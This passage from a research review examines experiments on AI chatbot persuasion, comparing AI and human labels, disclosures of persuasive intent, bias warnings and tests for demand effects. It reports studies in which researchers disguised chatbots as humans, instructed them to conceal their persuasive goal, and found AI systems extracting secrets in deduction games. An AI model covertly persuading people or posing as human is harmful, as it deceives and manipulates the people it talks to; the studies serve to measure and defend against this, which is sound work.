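If the excluded people did not move at all, this comes to 8.8 points, 1.7 more than under the AI label. If they moved by 7.1 points, like the average person in the AI group, it comes to 11.0 points, 4.0 more. Boissin and colleagues could have missed a gap of either size, so the two experiments may disagree less than their headline results suggest. Ballot and colleagues found that the excluded people resembled the others in age, education and initial confidence, but none of these measures how easily a person is persuaded. They acknowledge that they may have kept the people who were most easily deceived.

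Whether to count the doubters depends on what one wants to estimate. They are irrelevant to the effect on someone who fully believes that the AI is a person, though removing them after the conversation is a poor way to isolate that effect. They do belong in the average effect of a campaign in which an AI poses as a person, because some of its targets would also see through the disguise. Ballot and colleagues' participants may have been more alert than most, since Prolific had invited only people who had agreed to take part in deceptive studies. However, the researchers worked hard to disguise the AI, adding delays and spelling mistakes, inventing a background story for each supposed human, and running the study only during office hours.

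The researchers also had to decide what the chatbot should do if a participant asked whether it was an AI, a question the Belmont Report leaves open. They instructed the model to admit that it was. This is more honest than instructing it to conceal the fact, but it also lets suspicious participants uncover the deception simply by asking.

Ballot and colleagues asked participants how neutral their partner had seemed, and those under the human label gave higher ratings. In a statistical analysis, these ratings accounted for nearly two-thirds of the difference between the labels. That would contradict the machine heuristic, according to which machines should seem more neutral than people. However, participants gave these ratings after the conversation, and someone who has just changed her mind has a reason to call her partner fair. Ballot and colleagues also note that a trainee journalist or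 social worker may sound more neutral than most people. Their experiment therefore compares an AI with particular kinds of human rather than with humans in general.

### Arguing back

Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments with co-author Jung in which the AI label increased persuasion. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening, with an LLM that argued for the opposite view. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

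In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, often because they thought that a machine cannot really hold an opinion or that its position is fixed in advance. Arguing with it therefore seemed pointless. Arguing back protects a person's view, so people who see no point in it lose that protection, even if they do not trust the machine. This explanation is different from both algorithm aversion and the machine heuristic.

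Tomaino and Jung tested this explanation by varying whether arguing seemed worthwhile. Participants argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank, when the researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded or gave them the goal of persuading their partner. The AI's relative advantage disappeared when participants received a message they could not answer. This fits the results of Gallegos and colleagues, who used written messages that participants could not argue with under any label.

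The experiments on conspiracy theories give this account less support. Tomaino and Jung found that people who thought they were talking to an AI used fewer words such as "but" and "however". Boissin and colleagues found no significant differences in words that connect arguments, although their participants wrote in simpler language to an AI. Ballot and colleagues asked participants about counterarguing and found no significant difference. If anything, people reported slightly more of it under the AI label, and they felt more strongly that the chatbot threatened their freedom to decide.

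The results may conflict because the studies differed in topic and in the human partner they described. People who discuss exercise with a stranger have little at stake, so they may argue mainly for the pleasure of winning, which disappears if the partner cannot be won over. Someone who believes that the authorities lied about a vaccine has reasons to object whoever she is talking to. Tomaino and Jung's participants thought they were talking to another participant, whose opinion deserved no special respect, while Boissin and colleagues described an expert. An AI may well be more persuasive than a random stranger and less persuasive than a trainee journalist, in which case the effect of an AI label depends on the human it is compared with.

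Tomaino reports the direction of the effects but not their size, so it is hard to say whether less arguing back would outweigh an aversion to AI as large as the one Ballot and colleagues found. Still, these experiments are the best evidence that telling participants about the AI could make a study overestimate how well the same AI would persuade people who think it is human.

### When people have a reason to avoid an AI

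In all of these experiments, participants lost nothing by listening to a machine. Gausen's talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* describes an AISI experiment in which participants had an incentive not to share information if their conversation partner was an AI. The 16,000 participants played social deduction games, where players hide information and try to work out what others are hiding. Gausen reports that AI systems were still better than humans at extracting secret information from them.

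This suggests that people who would want to treat an AI differently often fail to do so when nobody tells them they are dealing with one. Participants may have mistaken the AI for a person, or they may have suspected it was an AI and given the information away anyway; the result does not show which. Telling some players outright that their partner was an AI would show how much of the AI's success depended on hiding its identity. People can also lose this kind of game by giving up a secret without changing their minds about anything.

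### What a label experiment cannot reveal

In the notation used earlier, label experiments compare *E*(in a study, told it is an AI) with *E*(in a study, told it is a human). Both groups know that researchers are observing them, so the difference measures the effect of the label but not the effect of study awareness. The label's effect may also depend on study awareness. A participant who reads that a policy expert wrote a message has a university's assurance that this is true, whereas someone who sees the same message online has to decide whether the account is genuine. Participants may therefore trust a human label in a study more than people outside one trust an AI posing as a human.

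The labels can also change what participants think the study is about. A participant told that an expert AI model wrote a message may conclude that the researchers are studying AI, while one told that a policy expert wrote it may conclude that they are studying the policy. The first participant has a better clue to the hypothesis, which could raise or lower the change she reports. A small difference in results between the labels could therefore come from reporting rather than persuasion.

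The experiments provide little evidence about people who see no label but recognise an AI anyway. Many people do, especially in conversation. In an experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 98 to 99 per cent of participants knew that they faced an AI. A label gives such people no new information, so comparing a labelled chatbot with an unlabelled one will show almost no difference, even if believing that one is talking to a machine has a large effect. Testing the effect of that belief requires a convincing human disguise, which is why Ballot and colleagues took such care over theirs.

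The AI in these experiments also mostly made honest arguments. Boissin et al. and Ballot et al. used it to talk people out of false beliefs, and Gallegos et al. had it write fact-based appeals for policies. A manipulative AI might invent a personal experience, claim to be a nurse or pretend to be a friend. These tactics depend on the target believing that a person wrote the message, so a truthful label should weaken them much more than fact-based arguments.

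Finally, a label can reduce the population effect without changing the conversation effect, for example if customers in real sales calls hang up when they hear that the caller is a chatbot.

### When AI identity matters

The persuader's identity seems to matter most when it gives people a reason to believe or doubt what they are told. It matters for a photograph, and it should matter for a personal story or an appeal to friendship. It matters much less when an AI offers facts and arguments on a topic people don't feel strongly about. Health may be an exception, although the best evidence for this comes from an experiment that excluded many of the people who suspected the persuader's stated identity was false. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, quotes Boissin's warning that finding no label effect in one setting does not mean source effects never matter.

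The effect of a label also depends on what people associate with it. In the experiments above, the label usually said only that the author was an AI, sometimes an expert one. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot became less persuasive when researchers gave participants a reason to think it was politically biased. A strong version of the message about bias lowered participants' ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness by 0.31 SD. A bare AI label may have little effect mainly because most people do not yet take it as a sign of bias. If that changes, as Ballot and colleagues suspect it already has, the same label will have a larger effect, and results from 2024 will be a poor guide to it.

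Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people are informed they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. It also requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A developer predicting a chatbot's effect on people in Europe therefore doesn't need to correct for the AI label if the chatbot is lawful, only if it poses as a person.

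The size and even the direction of that correction remain uncertain. Suppose a study tells participants that the persuader is an AI, but the real targets believe it is human. Gallegos and colleagues' estimate implies that the study would understate persuasion by about a tenth, though the interval includes zero error. Ballot and colleagues' published figures imply that it would miss 45 per cent of the effect, or between about 20 and 35 per cent under the two assumptions about the excluded doubters. For a casual disagreement with a supposed fellow participant, Tomaino's experiments imply that the study would instead overstate persuasion.

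## Experiments that disclose the intent to persuade

In the label experiments, researchers varied what participants knew about the persuader's identity but not about its aim. Persuasion knowledge, counterarguing and reactance all depend on people realising that someone wants to change their minds. Researchers have recently tested the effect of this knowledge in four sets of experiments with chatbots. In two of them, a warning cut persuasion by about half. In a third, warnings that the chatbot was politically biased cut it by about a quarter. In the fourth, telling people the chatbot's aim made no detectable difference.

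### An AI label compared with a full disclosure

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, ran the most direct test. In late July 2026, 1,500 UK adults from Prolific each rated one of 60 policies, talked with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again on the same 100-point scale. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, followed the fact-heavy instructions that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, including one to conceal its goal. Participants had to stay for two rounds and could continue for up to six.

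Only the information on the survey page differed between the three groups:

- The no-disclosure group saw an ordinary chat window.
- The AI-label group first saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a note that their partner was a chatbot, not a person. A banner repeated the label throughout the chat.
- The intent-disclosure group saw the same card with several additions. They read that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, which side it would take, that it would use facts and expert opinion, and that it had orders not to reveal its goal during the conversation. They could also read the instructions themselves, and their banner repeated that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion".

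Every participant had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds. The server running the chatbot had no record of anyone's group, so the chatbot could not adapt to the disclosure. Participants gave their first rating before they saw a card, which avoids the anticipatory shifts that Wood and Quinn found in people expecting a persuasive message.

Support for the policies rose by 12.6 points with no disclosure, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the intent disclosure. After adjusting for people's first ratings, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated that the intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with no disclosure (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2). They estimated a reduction for every one of the 60 policies, but their method pulls each policy's estimate towards the average, so this is weaker evidence of a consistent effect than it appears. An AI-text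 detector flagged 92 participants as having written some or all of their text with AI. Without them, the estimated reduction was 7.2 points.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to check whether the AI label's effect on persuasion was negligible. When an ordinary significance test finds no difference between two groups, the groups may be alike or the study may be too small. The researchers decided in advance to treat differences smaller than 3.7 points (about 0.15 SD) in either direction as negligible. They then tested whether the label could have lowered persuasion by at least that much and whether it could have raised it by at least that much, and rejected both possibilities. Equivalently, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the estimated difference of 0.06 points ran from −1.97 to 2.08, entirely within those bounds.

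A bound of 3.7 points is wide, at almost 30 per cent of the effect without a disclosure. The interval supports a stronger conclusion, that the label changed the effect by no more than about a sixth. But 98 to 99 per cent of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and 30 per cent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one, so the result applies only to chatbots that people already recognise as AI.

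### What the disclosure changed

After the second rating, participants answered three questions about persuasion knowledge, such as whether their partner had tried to influence their opinion. On a scale from 1 to 7, the no-disclosure group averaged about 4.6, already above the midpoint. Disclosing the intent to persuade raised the average by 0.57 points, while the AI label did not raise it.

The no-disclosure group had good reason to suspect that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. In every group, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr presented the conversation as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy", and the chatbot started arguing for one side in its first message. The experiment therefore compared people who had a fair idea of the chatbot's aim with people who knew it for certain. People with no suspicion might have moved by more than 12.6 points.

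People in the intent-disclosure group also reported more counterarguing, by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale compared with the AI-label group. In their chat messages, 15.5 per cent of them used a phrase of open disagreement such as "not convinced" or "I doubt", compared with 7.1 per cent of those who saw no disclosure and 7.5 per cent of those who saw only the label. The intent-disclosure group had more opportunities to use such a phrase because they wrote more messages, but the difference was small (3.4 messages against 3.0 in the no-disclosure group). Anger rose by only 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant. Reactance should leave people irritated, so these results favour counterarguing over reactance.

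The self-reports are weaker evidence than the chat messages because participants gave them after their final attitude rating. Someone who notices that she has not changed her mind may conclude that she argued back.

The effect is surprisingly large given the older forewarning research. Participants rated the importance of their policy at about 43 out of 100, and Wood and Quinn found almost no resistance on topics that mattered little to people. One possible reason is that participants could read the chatbot's actual instructions, and the warning stayed on the screen while they chatted. They could also tell the chatbot their objections, which isn't possible with a recorded speech.

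The average probably understates the effect on people who took in the disclosure, because only 79 per cent of the group remembered it correctly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared this group with the AI-label group, 1.4 per cent of whom wrongly remembered seeing an intent disclosure. If the disclosure affected only people who remembered it, its effect on them was:

6.66 ÷ 0.777 = 8.57 points

Here 6.66 is the average difference between the groups in this analysis, and 0.777 is the difference in the share who remembered a disclosure. If these people would otherwise have moved by about 13 points, the disclosure removed about two-thirds of the effect. That estimate is probably too high, because someone can respond to a warning and forget it ten minutes later.

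It is unclear which part of the disclosure caused the effect, because participants learned the chatbot's aim, its side, its method and its order to conceal the aim all at once. Such an order is a reason to distrust a chatbot in general, and an ordinary consent form would not mention one.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the population effect. Of the 1,025 people who reached a card, only 15 left before the chat began, ten of them in the intent-disclosure group. But participants were paid and had to chat to finish the survey, whereas the targets of a real campaign could leave. Those targets might also turn against the campaign, since participants who saw the intent disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. Both risks give a campaign reason to hide its aim.

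### A warning about AI in general

A much vaguer warning can also reduce persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested such a warning in two studies of Americans. In the first, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The model argued against the participant's initial position, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant had started near the middle.

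Before the chat, some participants read a general warning that language models are not always accurate or balanced and can have motives other than giving accurate information. It added that people can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. The warning did not mention the chatbot they were about to use. In the second study, another group read the same warning and also learned that their chatbot had instructions to persuade them, and in which direction.

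| Study and warning | Reduction in attitude change (points) | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Housing policy, general warning | 1.81 | 0.74 to 2.89 |
| 15 political questions, general warning | 3.23 | −0.04 to 6.51 |
| 15 political questions, general warning plus aim and direction | 3.50 | 0.06 to 6.93 |

Naming the aim and direction made no detectable difference, though a rough calculation from the published test suggests that it could still have changed the effect by about 3 points either way. It would make sense for any difference to be small, because participants could see the chatbot's direction after a message or two, and someone who reads a warning about manipulative AI just before a political chat with an AI will probably assume that it applies to that chat.

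Orchinik and Rand pooled both studies and found that the warnings reduced attitude change by 48 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 60). The general warning alone reduced it by 46 per cent (33 to 58). Trust in generative AI did not fall significantly, so the warning seems to have made people wary of the conversation rather than of AI as a whole.

The interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate of one half. Orchinik and Rand expressed the difference in each comparison as a percentage of the change among unwarned people and pooled the percentages. When they pooled the differences in points instead, the reduction was 2.1 points, only about a quarter of the pooled 8.4-point change among unwarned people. A quarter is not necessarily the better estimate, because the 8.4 points are very uncertain (interval 0.5 to 16.3) and the two methods can weight the studies differently.

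However, both percentages may understate the share of real persuasion that the warnings removed. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a less extreme one the second time, whether or not anyone has persuaded them. Because the model usually argued against people's first answers, this drift would look like persuasion, and a warning is unlikely to reduce it.

### Conspiracy believers who know what is coming

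The main contrary evidence comes from Costello and colleagues. In their first experiment, 1,290 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4, which in most versions argued against the theory with evidence. In the Overt version, participants first read that the AI would try to persuade them that their belief was not true. In the Adversarial version, they first read that they would debate the AI and that each side would try to persuade the other. According to Nautilus' *Conspiracy Theorists Can Be Deprogrammed* (2025), the researchers wanted to test a popular explanation of their earlier results, that AI changes minds because people see it as unbiased.

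| Version | Participants | Average fall in belief (95 per cent confidence interval) | Difference from standard version (95 per cent credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 333 | 10.9 points (8.7 to 13.1) | |
| Overt | 132 | 9.1 points (5.7 to 12.5) | −1.79 (−6.11 to 2.48) |
| Adversarial | 131 | 11.9 points (8.0 to 15.7) | 0.65 (−3.62 to 4.86) |

A 95 per cent credible interval contains the true difference with 95 per cent probability, given the model and its starting assumptions. Both intervals include zero, so neither disclosure detectably weakened the AI's effect. Costello and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which showed that the data were about 6.5 times as likely under no difference as under a difference for the Overt version, and 8.8 times as likely for the Adversarial version.

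These groups were too small for the experiment to reliably detect anything but a large drop in persuasion. At 80 per cent power, the smallest detectable drop was 5.8 points for the Overt version (53 per cent of the standard effect) and 6.3 points for the Adversarial version (58 per cent). Even if the disclosures had halved persuasion, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found, the experiment would have missed it at least a quarter of the time. The interval for the Overt version just includes a halving.

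In both versions, participants learned that the AI would try to change their minds, so the results are more informative together. Averaging them, allowing for their shared comparison group, gives a drop of about 0.6 points, with a 95 per cent interval from a drop of 4.0 to a rise of 2.8. This rough calculation from the published figures makes a halving (5.4 points) unlikely, but a drop of a third is still possible.

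### Warnings about political bias

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. These beliefs fall somewhere between political attitudes and conspiracy beliefs. GPT-4.1 was told to stay truthful and tried to talk each participant out of the belief over three rounds.

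Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version also described political donations and statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and included a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Others read only that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts and that people should treat them as helpful tools, not as final authorities. None of these warnings mentioned that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

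Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The partisan warning reduced this change by 23 per cent, and the stronger version reduced it by 28 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 40). People who read the general warning changed their minds by only 0.03 points less than people who read no warning. The standard error of this difference was 0.09 points, so the data are hard to reconcile with a reduction of more than about 17 per cent.

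In contrast to this null result, Orchinik and Rand found that a general warning reduced persuasion by almost half. Both studies used an impersonal warning that AI can be biased, but Orchinik and Rand also told participants that an AI can have motives and that people can direct it to manipulate. Advice to be cautious may have little effect unless it gives people a reason to think that someone is trying to influence them.

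### Why the results differ

The table shows the main results on a common scale. A negative number means persuasion was stronger after the disclosure. The intervals for the first and fourth rows are rough calculations from published figures, which assume the effect without a disclosure is known exactly.

| Source | What participants learned | Subject | Reduction in persuasion (95 per cent interval) |
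|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The AI's aim, side, method and order to conceal the aim | UK policies | 54% (35 to 73) |
| Orchinik and Rand | People can prompt AI to persuade or manipulate | US political issues | 46% (33 to 58) |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT leans towards the opposing party, strong version | Economic beliefs | 28% (16 to 40) |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | AI systems may be biased | Economic beliefs | 2% (−12 to 17) |
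| Costello and colleagues | The AI will try to persuade you | Conspiracy beliefs | 16% (−25 to 51) |
| Costello and colleagues | You will debate the AI | Conspiracy beliefs | −6% (−51 to 30) |

Chance and small samples explain part of the disagreement. The interval for the Overt version overlaps the intervals for both experiments in which persuasion fell by about half, so the Overt result on its own is compatible with the same effect in all three. The debate version makes a shared effect less likely, because its participants changed their minds slightly more than people who had the standard conversation.

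The effect of a warning may also depend on the topic, and Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs. A contested policy has good arguments on both sides, so someone who learns that a chatbot is meant to persuade them has reason to think it is leaving some of those arguments out. That intent matters less when the chatbot explains that a rod held up the flag on the Moon, because people can check the explanation against the photograph. However, the results on economic beliefs count against a simple division between attitudes and facts. Partisan warnings still weakened the correction of those beliefs, which are largely factual, though also more political than most conspiracy theories.

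Ratings of personal importance were similar across the studies. Conspiracy believers rated their theory's importance at 3.6 on a scale from 0 to 8, which is proportionally close to the 43 out of 100 that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recorded for policies. The comparison is loose because the questions were different, but the ratings don't suggest that one group cared far more than the other.

Evidence alone does not protect an AI's persuasiveness from a warning about its motives. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used a chatbot that relied on facts, and the disclosure still halved its effect. Orchinik and Rand found no sign that their warning's effect varied across topics or between factual and emotional appeals, although their estimates for individual topics were imprecise. Costello and colleagues showed that evidence was essential to their effect, since belief fell by only 3.8 points when they instructed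 the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning. Their standard conversations contained about 26 factual claims and answered the participant's own stated reasons. Evidence tailored in this way may protect against a warning, but nobody has tested this directly.

The wording of the disclosures differed a great deal. In the Overt version, Costello and colleagues added a sentence telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds, but the same paragraph of instructions still went on to reassure them that it was "neutral and non-judgmental". Participants in the two experiments with the largest reductions read about concealment or manipulation, with no reassurance. The partisan warnings also gave people a specific reason for distrust, and they worked better than the general statement that AI may be biased.

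Wording is probably the most important of these explanations, followed by topic, but the existing experiments are not enough to confirm this. Every experiment in which a warning clearly worked concerned politics, and the only experiment on conspiracy theories used the mildest disclosure of persuasive intent. Showing the full card from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr to conspiracy believers would separate the effect of wording from that of topic. The date may also matter, because Costello and colleagues had their result by May 2025 and people may since have become quicker to suspect chatbots.

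### Resistance or reluctance to admit a change

A warned participant may report less change because she resisted the chatbot, which lowers the true change, *E*(informed), or because she changed her mind and did not report it, which lowers the reporting part, *R*. All four teams measured attitudes immediately after the conversation, in the same survey as the warning, so the final ratings alone cannot separate these two explanations.

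In its simplest form, the good-subject theory predicts that participants who want to help the researchers will report more change once they know that the chatbot is there to persuade them. The opposite happened, but some participants may read a warning as a hint that the researchers want to see resistance. Orchinik and Rand's warning also sounds like consumer advice, and people who have just read it may be embarrassed to admit that the chatbot persuaded them anyway.

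Participants' behaviour during the chats suggests that much of the resistance was real. Participants in the intent-disclosure group disagreed openly before they gave their final rating, so they cannot have invented the disagreement afterwards to justify it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, the journal version of the study of economic beliefs, adds evidence from 2,010 transcripts. The researchers had another language model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant had argued more. People who saw the strong partisan warning wrote more and argued more than people who saw no warning, but they were not detectably more dismissive. Some could have argued for show, but this takes more effort than moving a slider.

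Reluctance to admit a change would also have to be very common to halve the reported effect. If people who saw the intent disclosure had really moved by 13 points on average, like those who saw only the AI label, about half of them would have had to hide their whole change to produce the reported 6.3 points.

Participants' opinions of the chatbot are a poor guide to whether disclosure reduces persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing the intent to persuade made people rate the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, but such ratings can worsen without any loss of persuasion, as they did when Wei and colleagues revealed their hidden sensors.

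A decision with money at stake would be better evidence. In the housing study by Orchinik and Rand, participants chose which of two organisations should receive a $100 donation: Right to the City, which opposes gentrification, or Smart Growth America, which promotes zoning reform. The researchers scored this choice as 0 or 100, averaged it with the answers to four attitude questions, and reported only the combined result, so it is unknown whether the warning changed which organisation people chose. If it did, the case for real resistance would be stronger, though people can also choose a donation to please researchers.

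Most of the drop probably reflects real resistance rather than participants hiding that they changed their minds, but no one has measured how much. Either way, a study that warns participants underestimates how much the same chatbot would persuade people who weren't warned, but the warning protects participants only if they really resist.

### What this means for consent forms

A consent form that reveals the intent to persuade could halve the measured effect, at least on political issues. A form that reveals only that participants will talk to an AI probably changes the effect little if they would have recognised the AI anyway. If they would otherwise have believed that the AI was human, the label experiments are the relevant evidence, and their results are mixed.

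A halving is closer to the upper end of the plausible range than to the middle. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr put their disclosure on its own page just before the chat, made people wait ten seconds and kept a reminder on the screen. A consent form comes earlier, and many people skim it. A sentence about "how AI can influence opinions" in the middle of a page may have no more effect than the sentence Costello and colleagues added to their instructions. But participants do not need to know the details. The general warning Orchinik and Rand used was only a few sentences long and did not mention the study's chatbot.

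Hackenburg and colleagues apparently did not mention the intent to persuade in their consent form, so the form is unlikely to have halved the effects they measured. But many of their participants had taken part before and had probably read the debriefing, so they may have been closer to the intent-disclosure group than to the no-disclosure group.

The exact wording of the disclosure therefore matters when someone uses a persuasion result as evidence of safety. Researchers in two studies might both describe their participants as "informed", even if participants in the first read that they might talk to an AI and those in the second read that the AI would try to manipulate them. On political topics, the same chatbot could look twice as persuasive in the first study as in the second.

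## Tests for demand effects

Participants who want to help the researchers may report more change than took place, which makes the reporting part of the measured effect, *R*, positive. To test for this, some researchers have told participants which result to expect and checked whether their answers shifted toward it. Others have measured outcomes that a wish to please should influence less, such as opinions months later, real donations and signatures on real petitions.

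### Telling participants the hypothesis

In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five well-known political science experiments in online surveys with more than 12,000 participants. In one, people read an article about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some versions stressed the group's right to free speech. In another, people chose between news articles from outlets friendly or unfriendly to their party. Before each experiment, the researchers told a random share of participants what the experiment was testing.

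The researchers gave some participants only a hint of the hypothesis and showed others the full hypothesis. In one survey, they showed different groups opposite predictions, because people who already lean towards the predicted answer would give it whether or not they wanted to please the researchers. In the last three surveys, they also offered some participants a $0.25 bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis.

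Mummolo and Peterson then calculated how much this knowledge changed each experiment's result:

demand effect = effect among people told the hypothesis − effect among people not told

Participants who knew the hypothesis showed no sign of helping to confirm it. The only result close to statistical significance was in the opposite direction, and it did not recur in a repeat of that experiment. The bonus sometimes shifted the results of individual experiments in the expected direction, but made no detectable difference on average.

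This null result is weaker evidence than the large sample suggests, because many participants did not take in what they read. Among participants given no extra information, 33 per cent later picked the correct hypothesis from a list. Stating the hypothesis explicitly raised that share by only 10 to 22 percentage points in the first two surveys. If knowing the hypothesis shifted a person's answer by 0.3 SD, informing another 10 to 22 per cent of participants would shift the average by only 0.03 to 0.07 SD, which is easy to miss. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, discusses this objection and credits it to a researcher named Sood.

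### Asking participants for a favour

Researchers can also create a demand effect on purpose and use its size to bound any hidden one. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, did this with about 19,000 participants and 11 standard tasks from economics. In a weak version, they told participants that they expected them to choose a higher (or lower) amount than they normally would. In a strong version, they told participants that they would "do us a favor" by choosing a higher (or lower) amount.

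Let *a* be the average answer people would give if they did not care what the researchers wanted. Let *a*⁺ be the average among people asked for a higher answer, and *a*⁻ the average among people asked for a lower one. If these requests influence people at least as much as any hint already in the study, then:

*a*⁻ ≤ *a* ≤ *a*⁺

Most experiments compare two groups, here labelled 1 for the treated group and 0 for the comparison group. The true effect then lies between two limits:

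*a*⁻(1) − *a*⁺(0) ≤ true effect ≤ *a*⁺(1) − *a*⁻(0)

To estimate the lower limit of the treatment effect, researchers ask the treated group for low answers and the comparison group for high ones, so that demand reduces the measured effect as much as possible. They reverse the requests to estimate the upper limit.

In one task, participants pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. Some participants earned one cent per 100 points and others earned nothing extra. The table shows average scores with the strong requests, calculated from the published averages.

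| | Asked to work less hard | No request | Asked to work harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment for points | 1,020 | 1,364 | 1,620 |
| One cent per 100 points | 1,796 | 1,904 | 1,968 |

Without any request, payment raised the score by 540 points (1,904 − 1,364). The lower limit is 176 points (1,796 − 1,620) and the upper limit is 948 (1,968 − 1,020). Payment therefore increased effort even if demand was as strong as an outright request for a favour, although the size of the increase is very uncertain. The weak requests give much narrower limits of 530 and 588 points.

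The method fails if many people do the opposite of what researchers ask. To check this, de Quidt and colleagues had 999 people do a task twice, adding a strong request the second time. About 65 per cent moved in the requested direction, 30 per cent did not change their answer and 5 per cent moved in the opposite direction. The method also assumes that the request outweighs any hint already in the study, but researchers cannot test this directly.

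Across all 11 tasks, the average gap between people asked to give high answers and people asked to give low ones was 0.13 SD with the weak requests and 0.6 SD with the strong ones. Demand effects in an ordinary study are therefore probably small, but many people will change their answers if a researcher plainly asks them to.

More recent work has found even less compliance. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested whether a dishonest researcher could use the strong requests to erase or reverse established findings. They recruited 236 students, 756 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, and 732 people from Prolific, which supplies participants for many AI persuasion studies. On Prolific, requests for higher and lower answers each shifted answers by 0.10 SD on average in the requested direction.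 On MTurk, answers under the two requests differed by 0.23 SD, compared with 0.6 SD in the earlier experiments. Winichakul and colleagues suggest that changes in the participant pool, the design or their own quality checks could explain the difference.

None of the requests erased or reversed a real effect, but in the online samples they created a false one in a comparison where earlier research had found no difference. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review this literature in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that the potential impact of demand is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

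### From a survey question to a conversation

These results come mostly from short tasks and single survey questions, where participants have few clues to what the researchers want. Mummolo and Peterson point out that a participant usually sees only one version of an experiment and would have to imagine the others to work out the hypothesis. In a typical AI persuasion study, participants answer the same rating question before and after a conversation in which the AI argues for one side, so the hypothesis is much easier to guess. That difference alone may not matter much, since people who were told the hypothesis did not help to confirm it, but conversations also differ from survey questions in other ways.

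On a panel chosen to represent the US population, about 65 per cent of people failed an attention check. De Quidt and colleagues found that attentive people on this panel responded more strongly to the researchers' requests. Someone who has just written five replies to a chatbot has probably been following the study more closely than the average survey respondent, so inattention probably does less to limit demand effects.

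A chatbot also restores some of the social contact that online surveys remove. Participants in laboratory studies picked up many of their cues from research staff, so theorists considered automated studies the least likely to produce demand effects. But after ten minutes with a courteous chatbot, a participant may find it awkward to report that nothing it said made any difference, and she might exaggerate its effect to please the chatbot rather than the researchers. An unaware target might be just as polite to the chatbot, but this would not change how she votes.

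Finally, participants give their second rating while they still remember the first. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded in 2021 that asking the same question before and after a treatment does not distort results, and many researchers have since cited them to justify this design. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* challenges this conclusion because it rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey takers.

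An AI persuasion study could easily test for demand effects directly. Before the final rating, researchers could tell a random half of each group that they expect people to agree more with the policy, and the other half that they expect people to agree less. The strong wording would be safer, because a weak request might not outweigh the hint about what the researchers want that participants get from ten minutes of one-sided argument. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr came close to this design, but their card revealed what the chatbot was trying to do, not what the researchers expected to find. It is unclear whether anyone has run such a test, so the evidence on demand effects in AI persuasion is indirect.

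### Comparing stronger and weaker persuaders

If participants only reported the change they thought researchers wanted, it should matter little who had tried to persuade them. The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* offer a check on this. Their procedure was similar to that of Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), but the persuader was either an AI or a person, and the researchers did not tell participants which.

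The human persuaders ranged from ordinary Prolific users to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many later returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

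| Human persuaders | Effect compared with placebo (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific users | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

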